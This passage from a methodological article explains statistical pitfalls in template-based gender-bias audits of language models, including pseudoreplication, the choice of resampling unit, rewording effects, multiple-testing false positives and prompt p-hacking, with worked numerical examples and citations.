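The square root of the total is 0.0066, which is the actual standard deviation of the mean and more than three times the naive standard error. The t-test is significant when the mean is more than 1.97 naive standard errors from zero, or about 0.0039. This cut-off is only 0.60 actual standard deviations from zero. A normally distributed mean falls further out than that about 55 per cent of the time, so the test's false positive rate is about 55 per cent instead of the nominal 5 per cent.

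The 220 gaps give as much information about the mean as 21 independent ones would (0.0009 / 0.0000432). Adding emotion words hardly helps. With 1,000 of them, the correct standard error would still be 0.0060, but the naive one would shrink to 0.0003, and the false positive rate would rise to about 93 per cent. Doubling the number of person pairs to 22 would help more, lowering the correct standard error to 0.0049.

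Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, derives the general formula for data that share rows and columns in this way. For a complete table like this one, the variance of the mean is

(20 × 0.0004 + 11 × 0.0001 + 0.0004) / 220

The naive calculation leaves out the factors 20 and 11, the numbers of gaps that share a person pair or a word. In a set of 100 million Netflix film ratings, Owen puts the corresponding factors at about 646 for customers and 56,200 for films.

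### Averaging over the words

A simple remedy is to average the 20 gaps for each person pair and run the t-test on the 11 averages. In the constructed example, the averages have a variance of 0.0004 + 0.0004/20 = 0.00042, so the standard error is √(0.00042 / 11) = 0.0062. With 10 degrees of freedom, the cut-off rises from 1.97 to 2.23.

The word effects are missing from this calculation because every average contains the same 20 words. An unusual selection of words shifts all 11 averages together without changing the differences between them. The test therefore treats the emotion words as fixed. Its false positive rate is 5 per cent for a claim about other person pairs with these 20 words. For a claim that also covers other words, the rate is about 6 per cent here, and would be about 10 per cent if the word effects had a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.01.

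Averaging over person pairs instead, to get one value per word, works badly in this example. The false positive rate is still about 42 per cent, because the 20 word averages all contain the same 11 person pairs, whose effects are the largest source of uncertainty. Clustered standard errors and mixed models, discussed below, can account for both sentences that share a person pair and sentences that share a word. Owen's bootstrap can too. It repeatedly resamples person pairs and words separately, with replacement, and recalculates the mean from the sentences that combine them. On average, its variance in this example corresponds to a standard error of 0.0065, close to the correct 0.0066.

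Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi acknowledge that they made no correction for sentences sharing nouns and professions. Their published figures show that this matters for BERT, whose gap is not significant at their chosen level when the person pair is the unit. The spinster–bachelor average lies 0.364 from the overall mean of −0.040. Even if the other 19 person pairs had equal averages, the standard error of the mean across the 20 pairs would be 0.364/19 = 0.019, so t could be no further from zero than about −2.1. Their significance level requires an absolute value of about 3.4 with 19 degrees of freedom. The published figures do not allow the same check for the other two programs.

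The choice of words also affects the gap in their study. When they replaced the profession with "person", as in "This woman is a person", BERT's mean gap over the same 20 person pairs was 0.039, about the same size as the gap for the professions but with the opposite sign. With "flight attendant" it was −0.132. A test on person-pair averages can at most show a gap for the chosen professions, and a different list could have given a different sign.

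### Sign-flip, Wilcoxon and McNemar tests

Three common alternatives to the t-test do not assume that the mean difference is normally distributed. All three calculate how often a result at least as extreme as the observed one would occur if the female and male labels within each pair were arbitrary, but they use different statistics to measure how extreme a result is.

The sign-flip test is the randomization test described above, applied to the gaps themselves. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026), which traces the test to Fisher, gives the exact condition that reversing any of the signs must leave the joint distribution of the differences unchanged under the null hypothesis. The observed combination of signs and the same combination with every sign reversed always count towards the p-value, so with n units the p-value cannot fall below 2/2ⁿ. Five units can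 never give a p-value below 0.05, and six can reach 0.031. With 11 person pairs the minimum is 0.00098, which is above the threshold of 0.05/438 that Kiritchenko and Mohammad used, so no system could have passed that threshold in a sign-flip test on 11 person pairs, however large the gap.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the gaps from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative gaps separately. The six constructed gaps from the first example, sorted this way, are 0.01, −0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04. Tied gaps share their average rank, so the ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 4.5 and 6. The one negative gap contributes 1.5 to the total of 21. Of the 64 possible sign combinations, 6 are at least this lopsided in either direction, so p = 6/64 = 0.094. Changing the largest gap from 0.04 to 0.40 leaves its rank at 6 and the p-value at 0.094,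 whereas the same change cut the t value by more than half.

The Wilcoxon test has a slightly different null hypothesis from the t-test. Its null is that the gaps are symmetric around zero, so it can reject when the mean gap is zero but the distribution is skewed. If most person pairs have a small positive gap and a few have a large negative one, the two tests may indicate gaps in opposite directions.

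McNemar's test is for yes-or-no outputs, such as whether a model would interview an applicant. It uses only the discordant pairs, in which the two versions get different answers. Under the null hypothesis, "yes for the woman only" and "yes for the man only" are equally likely among these pairs. Suppose that in 200 constructed pairs of applications, 12 succeed only for the woman and 4 only for the man. The gap (female minus male) is 8/200, or 4 percentage points. The usual formula squares the difference between the two counts and divides by the number of discordant pairs, 8²/16 = 4, which gives a p-value of 0.046. With so few discordant pairs, the formula is only approximate. The exact probability that 16 tosses of a fair coin split 12 to 4 or more unevenly is 0.077, so the result is not significant at the 0.05 level.

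In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used McNemar's test to search for factors that change a model's decisions but that the model does not mention in its written reasoning. Their hiring task used 1,336 combinations of a CV and a job description, and they changed the applicant's gender through pronouns, first names or explicit labels. Five of the seven models showed at least one significant gender effect that they did not mention. All of these effects favoured women, by 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points.

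Using ranks or yes-or-no answers does not remove the need for independent pairs. McNemar's exact test is a sign-flip test in which every gap is 1, 0 or −1, and the Wilcoxon test is a sign-flip test on ranks. If the researcher runs either of these, or the sign-flip test on the raw gaps, on 220 related sentence pairs, the p-value will usually be too small.

### What to swap

The remedy is to swap the female and male labels in all of a person pair's sentences together. In another constructed example, four person pairs each appear with three emotion words, and the emotion word doesn't affect the gap. The gaps (female minus male) are 0.03 for sister and brother, 0.02 for aunt and uncle, 0.04 for daughter and son, and −0.01 for wife and husband, with a mean of 0.02. Keeping or swapping each pair's labels gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the table shows the eight in which daughter and son keep their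 labels.

| Person pairs with swapped labels | Mean gap |
|---|---|
| None (observed) | 0.020 |
| Wife/husband | 0.025 |
| Aunt/uncle | 0.010 |
| Aunt/uncle and wife/husband | 0.015 |
| Sister/brother | 0.005 |
| Sister/brother and wife/husband | 0.010 |
| Sister/brother and aunt/uncle | −0.005 |
| Sister/brother, aunt/uncle and wife/husband | 0.000 |

The other eight have the same means with the opposite sign. Four of the 16 means are at least 0.02 from zero, so p = 4/16 = 0.25. A single emotion word gives the same p-value, as it should, because the second and third words only repeat the same gaps.

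Swapping the twelve sentence pairs separately gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, of which only 46 have a mean at least 0.02 from zero, so p = 0.011. The same four person pairs now seem to provide strong evidence, but most of the 4,096 combinations mix positive and negative gaps within one person pair. For example, "my sister" might score 0.03 above "my brother" with one emotion word and 0.03 below with the next. The program never produces this pattern, because its gap comes from the person pair. The mixed gaps tend to cancel out, which makes the observed mean look exceptional.

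In the earlier example with 220 gaps, swapping single sentences produces means with a standard deviation of about 0.0020. This is the same as the naive standard error, so the false positive rate is again about 55 per cent. Swapping whole person pairs raises the standard deviation to about 0.0062, close to the true 0.0066. The remaining difference arises because this test also treats the emotion words as fixed. *Robust Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2024) proves that flipping whole groups of related observations gives the correct error rate in large samples. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) develops tests for the harder case where observations are related in more than one way, as they are here through both person pairs and words.

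### Choosing the unit in recent audits

Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, reports an extreme case of pseudoreplication from an audit of embedding models for recruitment. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and a recommendation system matches CVs to jobs with similar numbers. Yadav measured how similar the model made men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions, taking lower similarity as a sign of more gender bias. The first analysis compared every man's biography with every woman's, which gave up to 290 million pairs in one profession. A Mann–Whitney test, the unpaired counterpart of the Wilcoxon test, then compared two models whose similarity differed by 0.0046 and gave a p-value of practically zero. Each biography appeared in thousands of pairs, so there were far fewer independent observations than the test assumed.

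Yadav discarded this test, averaged the similarities within each profession and ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the 28 differences between models. Retraining by knowledge distillation lowered the similarity by 0.177 (p = 0.0000000075). That p-value is 2/2²⁸, the smallest possible with 28 professions, so the similarity fell in all of them. Another kind of retraining lowered the similarity by 0.012, which was not significant (p = 0.218).

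These tests compare models, not genders, but the choice of unit works the same way. Even with a valid unit, the measure may not be valid. When Yadav adjusted for the overall layout of each model's numbers, the effect of distillation became unstable and sometimes changed sign. The tiny p-value shows that the similarities fell consistently, but that doesn't necessarily mean gender bias increased.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, apply the block principle to rewordings. They asked models to judge people either one at a time or in direct comparison. For some models, they wrote each prompt in 54 ways and collected 25 answers to each wording. Their randomization test swaps all 1,350 answers to a prompt as one unit. With many prompts, there are too many combinations of swaps to list, so such tests use a random sample of them. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues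 (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, draw 10,000 combinations and calculate the p-value as (c + 1)/10,001, where c is the number of draws at least as extreme as the observed result. Adding one counts the observed arrangement and prevents a p-value of zero.

*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) applies the same reasoning to gender gaps. It audits six decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each possible answer so that other software can act on the most likely one. The test texts describe 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, and "yes" is always the favourable answer. Each decision appears with nine ages, five races and three genders. Comparing women with men of the same age and race gives 70 × 45 = 3,150 pairs.

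Havinga averages the 45 gaps (woman minus man) within each of the 70 decisions, because the 45 versions of a decision are too similar to treat all 3,150 gaps as separate observations. The analysis then runs a sign-flip test on the 70 averages, using 20,000 random combinations of signs. The gaps are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Five of the six models favoured women by 0.05 to 0.10, each with a p-value below 0.001 after correction for multiple tests. The sixth had a gap of 0.018, which was not significant (p = 0.11).

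A gap of 0.10 would raise a probability of 50 per cent to 52.5 per cent, so these effects are small. The test can detect them because they recur across many decisions. Changing the man to a woman altered the most likely answer in only 34 to 110 of the 3,150 pairs, depending on the model. McNemar's test on those pairs would have the original problem of treating the 45 versions of each decision as independent. Havinga's 70 averages avoid this problem and support a claim about similar decisions, but not about other ways of asking, because every text came with the same question.

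## Do templates that say the same thing give the same verdict?

Rewording a template often changes the verdict of its t-test, even when the meaning stays nearly the same. But a changed verdict is weak evidence that the gap has changed, because a test can detect a gap in one template and miss an equally large gap in another. Researchers have to compare the gaps themselves to find out whether the wording matters.

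### Forty rewordings of seven templates

Seshadri and colleagues studied the effect of wording using the seven emotional templates of the Equity Evaluation Corpus. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on about 1,200 tweets to estimate the probability that a text is positive. Then they wrote 40 rewordings of the templates by hand, changing the tense, switching between active and passive, replacing words with synonyms or adding a few words. For example, "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTION WORD]" became "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTION WORD] due to the situation". Some rewordings only added an exclamation mark. A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the rewordings and decided by majority vote which to keep.

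A paired t-test on each template gave one of three verdicts: higher scores for male sentences, higher scores for female sentences, or no significant gap.

| Original template | Verdict for the original | Rewordings with male higher | Rewordings with female higher | Rewordings with no significant gap | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [PERSON] feels [EMOTION WORD] | Male higher | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
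| [PERSON] found himself/herself in a/an [EMOTION WORD] situation | Male higher | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| [PERSON] made me feel [EMOTION WORD] | Male higher | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| [PERSON] told us all about the recent [EMOTION WORD] events | Male higher | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The conversation with [PERSON] was [EMOTION WORD] | Male higher | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTION WORD] | Male higher | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
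| I made [PERSON] feel [EMOTION WORD] | No significant gap | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | 28 | 1 | 11 | 13 |

Of the 13 rewordings with a changed verdict, nine lost a significant gap, three gained one and one reversed its direction.

Some of the rewordings are not close paraphrases. The paper's appendix lists "[PERSON] is dealing with a/an [EMOTION WORD] situation" under both of the first two originals. It fits the second but not the first, because someone dealing with an irritating situation does not necessarily feel irritated. Seshadri and colleagues required only that a rewording convey something similar.

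They state neither a significance level nor a correction for the number of tests, whereas Kiritchenko and Mohammad had divided their significance level by 438. At the 0.05 level, 47 tests would produce two or three false positives on average even if the model had no gender gap in any template.

### What a changed verdict shows

Suppose two templates have the same true gap and each test has power p. If the tests are independent, the probability that one is significant and the other is not is

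p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The verdicts disagree 32 per cent of the time when power is 80 per cent, and half the time when power is 50 per cent. Greenland and colleagues use the 32 per cent figure to explain why researchers so often misread two studies of the same effect as conflicting.

In the RoBERTa results, 13 of the 40 rewordings (32.5 per cent) changed the verdict, and 28 (70 per cent) had a significant gap in favour of male sentences. If every template had the same true gap and every test had a 70 per cent chance of detecting it, an average of 14 verdicts would change. The 35 rewordings of the six significant originals would account for 10.5 of these, and the five rewordings of the seventh original, which was not significant, would account for 3.5. Equal gaps and imperfect power could therefore explain the 13 changes observed.

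This does not prove that the gaps were equal. The 47 tests used the same model, person pairs and emotion words, so their errors are probably correlated. If "my wife" scores unusually low in one template, it probably does in the rewording too. If each test has 80 per cent power, two equal gaps get different verdicts 32 per cent of the time when the errors are independent, 23 per cent when their correlation is 0.5, and 14 per cent when it is 0.8. The stronger the correlation, the harder it is to attribute 13 changes to chance. The mean gaps and their standard errors would help to settle the question, but the paper reports only the verdicts.

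In a 2006 paper, Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern warned against comparing verdicts, because the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one is often not significant itself. Gelman's blog post *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”* gives the example of two experiments with estimated effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first effect is significant, with a p-value of 0.012, and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it is 1.1 standard errors from zero.

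The problem also affects p-values that are far apart. A later post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 from two identical experiments. Most researchers would call the first strong evidence and the second no evidence, yet the two estimates again differ by only 1.1 standard errors. Amrhein, Korner-Nievergelt and Roth (2017), in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, cite a calculation that after a first study with a p-value of 0.05, an exact repeat has an 80 per cent chance of a p-value between 0.00008 and 0.44.

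Two templates can also give the same verdict when their gaps differ. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, the estimated effect is 3 with a standard error of 1 in one experiment, and 12 with a standard error of 4 in another. Both have a p-value of 0.003, but the effects differ significantly from each other (p = 0.03). The 27 rewordings that kept their original's verdict may therefore include some that changed the gap considerably.

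### Comparing two templates directly

If the same person pairs and emotion words fill both templates, the researcher can compare the templates with another paired t-test. For each combination of person pair and emotion word, the researcher subtracts one template's gap from the other's, then tests whether the mean of these differences is zero. *A tutorial on using the paired t test for power calculations* describes the same "difference of differences" for psychology experiments.

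The table below adds two constructed rewordings to the constructed example with six pairs of sentences. All gaps are female minus male.

| Person pair and emotion word | Original | Rewording A | Rewording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| my sister / my brother, annoyed | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| my aunt / my uncle, irritated | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| this woman / this man, angry | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| my daughter / my son, furious | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
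| my mother / my father, enraged | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| my wife / my husband, glad | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Mean gap | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| p-value | 0.041 | 0.21 | 0.002 |

Rewording A changes the verdict from significant to non-significant, but its gaps are on average only 0.005 smaller than the original's (standard error 0.005, t = 1.0, p = 0.36). There is therefore little evidence that the rewording made a difference. Rewording B has the same verdict as the original, but its gaps are on average 0.025 larger (standard error 0.0022, t = 11.2, p = 0.0001).

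The direct test can be more precise than the separate ones because anything that affects a person pair equally in both templates cancels out. For rewording A, the standard error of the difference is 0.005, compared with 0.0073 for the mean gap in the original and 0.0106 for the mean gap in the rewording. If each person pair appears with many emotion words, the researcher should first average the differences for each pair, for the same reason as in a test of one template. With dozens of rewordings, a single model with a random slope for gender, discussed below, can estimate how much the gap varies between them.

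### Reversals and large swings

Low power is a poor explanation for the gap that reversed direction when the template was reworded. A test has 80 per cent power when the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The estimate would then have to miss the true gap by about 4.8 standard errors to be significant in the opposite direction, and the probability of that is about one in a million. The real probability is higher, because the usual standard error is too small when sentences share words. But a peculiarity of "my wife" that is the same in both templates can't make the gap positive in one and negative in the other.

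The paper's other three tasks measured the size of a bias without a significance test, so the objection about verdicts does not apply to them either. In natural language inference, a program decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "The doctor bought a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The man bought a bagel", so the correct answer is "neutral". Seshadri and colleagues compared the share of neutral answers for female and male words. The gap (female minus male) was −0.114 with the original template and 0.175 when they made the sentences passive.

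Another task had RoBERTa fill in a missing word, to measure whether it associated each trait on a list more with men or with women. With the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", it associated 22 per cent of the positive traits more with men. Changing "is" to "was" raised this to 67 per cent, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6 per cent. In the last task, detecting toxic comments that mention various social groups, one measure of unequal error rates rose by 127 per cent on average across 43 rewordings.

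Some of these changes are smaller than they appear. The paper reports that rewording reduced one measure of bias in the inference task by 81 per cent, from −0.037 to an average of 0.007. The three rewordings behind this average had a standard deviation of 0.058, so positive and negative gaps must have largely cancelled out. The percentages of traits can also exaggerate a change, because they count how many traits fall on either side of zero, and a small shift in the model's scores can move many traits across it.

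Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, found similar swings at about the same time. They modified Winogender and counted how often replacing "he" with "she" changed which person a program linked the pronoun to. For one program, this happened in 15 per cent of sentence pairs, rising to 25 per cent when they added a clause describing the worker, as in "the engineer, who was cruel". Some smaller changes could be noise. When they replaced words with synonyms, another program's share rose from 5.8 to 7.9 per cent, only five more of the 240 pairs.

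They also negated the verbs in the inference task, which changes the sentences' meaning but not the correct answer. One program's share of neutral answers fell from 42 to 13 per cent, while RoBERTa's rose from 15 to 20 per cent, so the two swapped ranks. Selvam and colleagues describe the fall as a reduction in bias, although by their own definition fewer neutral answers mean more bias.

### Wording or noise?

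A chat model can answer a reworded prompt differently just because its answers vary from one run to the next. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) separated the effect of rewording from this variation. They collected 200 statements that express stereotypes about gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics, and showed them to eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their bias score is the percentage of answers that endorse the stereotype. The study has no matched female and male sentences.

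In one experiment, researchers asked each model whether it agreed with each statement, using five equivalent questions such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The temperature was zero, and the answer had to be yes or no. For 40 of the statements per model, they also asked the identical question three times.

| Comparison | Combinations of model and statement | Share with a changed answer |
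|---|---|---|
| Five wordings | 1,600 | 17.1% |
| Three wordings, average of all ten possible sets | 320 | 10.5% |
| The same wording three times | 320 | 6.3% |

The fair comparison is 10.5 per cent with 6.3 per cent, so more than half of the apparent effect of three wordings would probably have occurred without any rewording. Five answers have more chances to differ than three, so comparing 17.1 per cent with 6.3 per cent would repeat the mistake in the early draft of *AgentFairBench*.

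The remaining difference is 4.25 percentage points, and its confidence interval depends on what the researchers resample.

| Unit of resampling | 95 per cent interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Each combination of model and statement | 0.97 to 7.47 |
| Statements, with all models kept together | 0.62 to 8.00 |
| Models, with all statements kept together | −0.53 to 8.97 |
| Models and statements | −2.38 to 11.06 |

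Wording probably matters for these eight models on average, but the last two intervals include zero, so the study can't show that the same holds for models in general. The models varied a lot. In one, the share of answers that changed was 15 percentage points higher across the three wordings than across the repeats, and in another it was about 8 points lower.

Changes in individual answers also affected the overall scores. Each model's percentage of endorsed stereotypes varied by 5 to 14 points across the five wordings. The models' ranking was more stable. Compared with the combined ranking, four of the wordings reversed the order of at most 3.6 per cent of model pairs, and the fifth reversed 14.3 per cent.

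Other recent studies also find that the effect of rewording depends on the model. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models, which developers use to score answers when they train chat models. Adding an instruction to the template changed 13 to 23 per cent of the choices between a stereotype and its opposite. The overall score changed sign for two models and moved by at most 0.10 for the other three. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) asked models to rate places on traits such as intelligence and morality. GPT-6 Luna gave nearly all places similar ratings. Four alternative templates revealed no bias that the original had missed, and mainly changed how often the model refused to answer. In one setting, refusals rose from 10 to 61 per cent when the researchers reversed the rating scale. In a paired test, a refusal for either sentence removes the whole pair,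 so a rewording can change the gap by changing which pairs remain.

Rewording a template can also reveal the purpose of the test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models chose different pronouns when the prompt drew attention to gender or included test instructions. One model preferred "he" with the original prompt and "they" when the prompt was clearly about gender. This shift recurred across models, so it is unlikely to be noise. Two prompts with the same literal meaning can therefore measure different things if only one looks like a bias test.

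### One template or many

In its main experiment, *BiAxisBias* varied the task, assigned role, perspective and tone as well as the wording, using 401 templates to collect 641,600 answers. Gan and colleagues then simulated small audits by drawing 200 of these answers per model. One design took all 200 from a single template, and another took them from 200 random combinations of template and statement. They compared the resulting bias scores with the average over the 360 templates that had a comparable multiple-choice answer.

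The single-template audits missed this average by a mean of 10.63 percentage points, and the spread-out audits by 1.86. The single-template audits also ranked 20.6 per cent of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4.8 per cent for the spread-out audits. Deliberately covering all 18 combinations of task, role, perspective and tone gave an error of 1.75 points, only slightly better than random selection.

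The figure of 10.63 points overstates the effect of rewording alone. Asking a model to agree with a statement as a sociologist is a different task from asking it to complete a sentence, so their bias scores can reasonably differ. The benchmark average also depends on which templates the researchers wrote and on the equal weight they gave each combination. It doesn't measure the model's true bias or reflect how often people ask such questions.

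Spreading sentences across more templates also makes estimates of the gender gap more precise. Suppose the mean gap varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.01, and individual gaps within a template vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.03. If all 220 gaps come from one template, the standard error of the mean gap, as an estimate for similar templates, is √(0.0001 + 0.0009/220) = 0.0102. With 20 gaps from each of eleven templates, it is √(0.0001/11 + 0.0009/220) = 0.0036.

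## How many false positives do dozens of template tests produce?

At a significance level of 0.05, 47 tests of templates without any gender gap produce 2.35 false positives on average, whether or not the tests are related. But the chance of at least one false positive is 91 per cent if the tests are independent, and usually lower if the templates share names and emotion words.

### The average number and the chance of at least one

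When the null hypothesis is true, a valid test has probability α, the significance level, of giving a false positive, so it gives α false positives on average. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, so m such tests give m × α false positives on average. In *Control of the mean number of false discoveries, Bonferroni and stability*, Gordon, Glazko and colleagues (2007) use this derivation for genetics, where one experiment may test thousands of genes, and point out that it holds however the tests depend on one another. Only tests with true null hypotheses count towards m. If 37 of 47 templates have a real gap, the other ten give 0.5 false positives on average at α = 0.05.

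The chance of at least one false positive requires an assumption about dependence. Each test of a true null hypothesis avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, all m avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − α)^m

| Tests at the 0.05 level | Average number of false positives | Chance of at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|
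| 7 | 0.35 | 30% |
| 40 | 2.00 | 87% |
| 47 | 2.35 | 91% |

### When templates share words

Templates filled with the same person pairs and emotion words do not give independent results. If the chosen pairs happen to favour men in one template, they will probably favour men in the others, so false positives tend to occur together. The table below compares four constructed cases. In each, none of the 47 templates has a gap and every test is valid at the 0.05 level, so the average is 2.35 false positives.

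| Relation between the 47 tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number when there is at least one | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 91% | 2.6 | 0.01% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between any two test statistics | 61% | 3.9 | 6% |
| Seven groups of six to eight tests, with identical results in each group | 30% | 7.8 | 4% |
| All identical | 5% | 47 | 5% |

In the last case, the researcher has in effect run one test and copied its result 46 times. Nineteen times out of twenty there are no false positives, and the other time there are 47. *Statistical tests for the intersection of independent lists of genes* (2012) gives the general rule that when tests come in equal-sized groups with identical results, the average number of false positives stays the same, but the variance of that number is multiplied by the group size.

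Simulations with weaker dependence show the same two effects. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared four simulated models of equal ability on the same 400 questions. The six pairwise tests gave at least one false positive in 19 per cent of 2,000 runs, compared with 26 per cent for independent tests. Gordon and colleagues simulated 1,255 genes, some with real effects. A correlation of 0.4 between the genes made the standard deviation of the number of significant results about five times as large.

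Agreement between templates is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If no template had a gap, ten significant results out of 47 would occur once in 10,000 studies if the tests were independent, but about once in 17 studies if the tests had a correlation of 0.5.

### The 47 sentiment tests

Seshadri and colleagues found a significant gap in 35 of their 47 tests of original and reworded templates. If they used the 0.05 level and each test was valid, chance alone would produce an average of 2.35 false positives. Dependence between the tests makes large numbers of false positives more likely, but the probability of 35 or more is still at most 2.35/35, or 6.7 per cent, because the average must be at least 35 times that probability.

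This limit follows from a rule that Rüger proved in 1978, which *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Vovk, Wang and Wang, 2020) discusses. Multiplying the kth smallest of K p-values by K/k gives a valid p-value for the hypothesis that there is no gap anywhere, however the tests are related. Here the 35th smallest of the 47 p-values is below 0.05, so the combined p-value is below 47/35 × 0.05, or about 0.067. Only an extreme form of dependence could produce 35 false positives that often. With a correlation of 0.5 between all the tests (second row of the table above), it would happen less than once in a thousand studies.

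The number of tests is therefore a poor explanation for the 35 significant results. But this calculation assumes that each test has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If the rate were 55 per cent, as in the constructed example with 220 related gaps, 47 tests would produce 26 false positives on average, and 35 would be unremarkable.

Male sentences scored higher in 34 of the 35 significant tests, but this does not rule out false positives. Such a split would be almost impossible if false positives were independent and equally likely to go either way. But all the templates use the same person pairs, so an unlucky selection of pairs would push most of the false positives in one direction.

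Even if the tests are valid, the total does not show which templates have a gap. About 95 per cent of templates without a gap give a non-significant result, so the 12 non-significant tests suggest that at most about 13 templates have no gap. Those 13 would produce about 0.6 false positives on average. The most doubtful result is the single rewording in which female sentences scored higher. A template without a gap produces a false positive in that direction 2.5 per cent of the time, so 13 independent templates without a gap would produce at least one such result in 28 per cent of studies.

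The same problem occurs outside research on bias. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, tested 60 combinations of prompt feature and task type to see which prompt changes are associated with better or worse answers. Eleven were significant at the 0.05 level, where chance alone would produce three on average, and two remained significant after correction. Some of the other nine are probably real, but we can't tell which from the uncorrected p-values.

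### 720 tests with five significant results

The number of significant results is sometimes far below m × α. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 multiple-choice questions in each of 18 subjects. They began each prompt with a persona, such as "You are a female", and checked whether the persona changed the number of correct answers. Within each subject and model they compared ten pairs of personas: one for sex, six for ethnicity and three for type of migrant. That makes 10 × 4 × 18 = 720 McNemar tests, of which 72 compared female with male.

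Only five of the 720 tests were significant, and two remained so after correction. At the 0.05 level, m × α is 36. At the 0.01 level it is 7.2, which would make five unsurprising. Sorokovikova and colleagues do not state the level, but judging by the accuracies they publish, it was probably 0.05. If two personas differ by d correct answers out of 100, the exact p-value is at least 2/2^d, and it reaches that minimum only if every question on which they disagree favours the same persona. A p-value below 0.01 therefore requires a difference of at least eight answers. Only two comparisons differ by that much, so exact tests at the 0.01 level could not have produced five significant results. The simpler approximate formula could have, but only if nearly all the disagreements in the largest comparisons favoured the same persona.

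An expectation of 36 is too high for two reasons. m × α is exact only if a true null hypothesis gives a p-value below 0.05 exactly 5 per cent of the time. For McNemar's test, the rate depends on the number of discordant questions, which only one persona gets right. With five or fewer, the exact test cannot give a false positive. With eight, only a split of 8 to 0 is significant, which happens by chance 0.8 per cent of the time. With ten, the rate is 2.1 per cent.

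*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) reports false positive rates calculated in thousands of scenarios. With 65 to 100 pairs and a nominal level of 5 per cent, the false positive rate averaged 2.6 per cent for the exact test, 4.8 per cent for the approximate formula, and 2.5 per cent for a common variant of the formula that subtracts one from the difference between the two counts.

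The second reason is that the personas barely changed the accuracies. Sorokovikova and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1, so the models' answers varied little. Reaching the 0.05 level in an exact test takes a difference of at least six correct answers, which only 15 of the 720 comparisons have. None of those 15 involves Qwen 2.5 Plus or Mixtral 8x22B, which together account for half of the tests, so neither model could have produced a significant result in an exact test.

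Two of the 15 compare female and male personas, both for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The gap (female minus male) was 6 percentage points in mathematics and −6 in philosophy. These results show no sign of a consistent gender gap, but they are weak evidence against one, because 100 questions would usually be too few to detect a real gap of three or four points in a single subject.

The same study found much clearer differences when it asked the models what salary a job applicant should request. Of 400 comparisons between personas, 111 were significant at the 0.05 level, compared with the 20 expected by chance. Each comparison used 30 repeated answers to one prompt per persona, so the results apply only to these prompts.

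### Tests missing from the count

All these calculations must use the number of tests the researcher ran, which may be much larger than the number reported in the paper. For example, an audit of seven templates, four emotions, two scoring methods and five models involves 280 tests. If there are no gaps, those tests will produce an average of 14 false positives at the 0.05 level. If the researcher reports only one of them, it will look like the result of a single test.

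Some researchers add tests one at a time. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a researcher whose first prompt shows no effect. The researcher rewords the instructions, changes the output format or adjusts the temperature until one version is significant, and reports only that one. If there is no gap and the attempts are independent, the chance of a significant result is 40 per cent within ten attempts and 51 per cent within 14. Similar wordings usually give related results, so the real chance is lower, but it still rises with each attempt.

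Reporting only the template with the smallest p-value has the same effect. In 47 independent tests with no true gap, the smallest p-value is below 0.015 about half the time. A reader who sees only that template would take 0.015 as fairly strong evidence of a gap.

Discarding templates is harmless if the choice does not depend on their results, as when Seshadri and colleagues let experts choose the rewordings by quality. Dropping a template because it "didn't work" is not harmless, even if the researcher believes the wording was poor. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) cites the view that failing to report the number and history of unsuccessful prompts is a significant oversight, because readers then cannot judge how easily the successful one could have arisen by chance.

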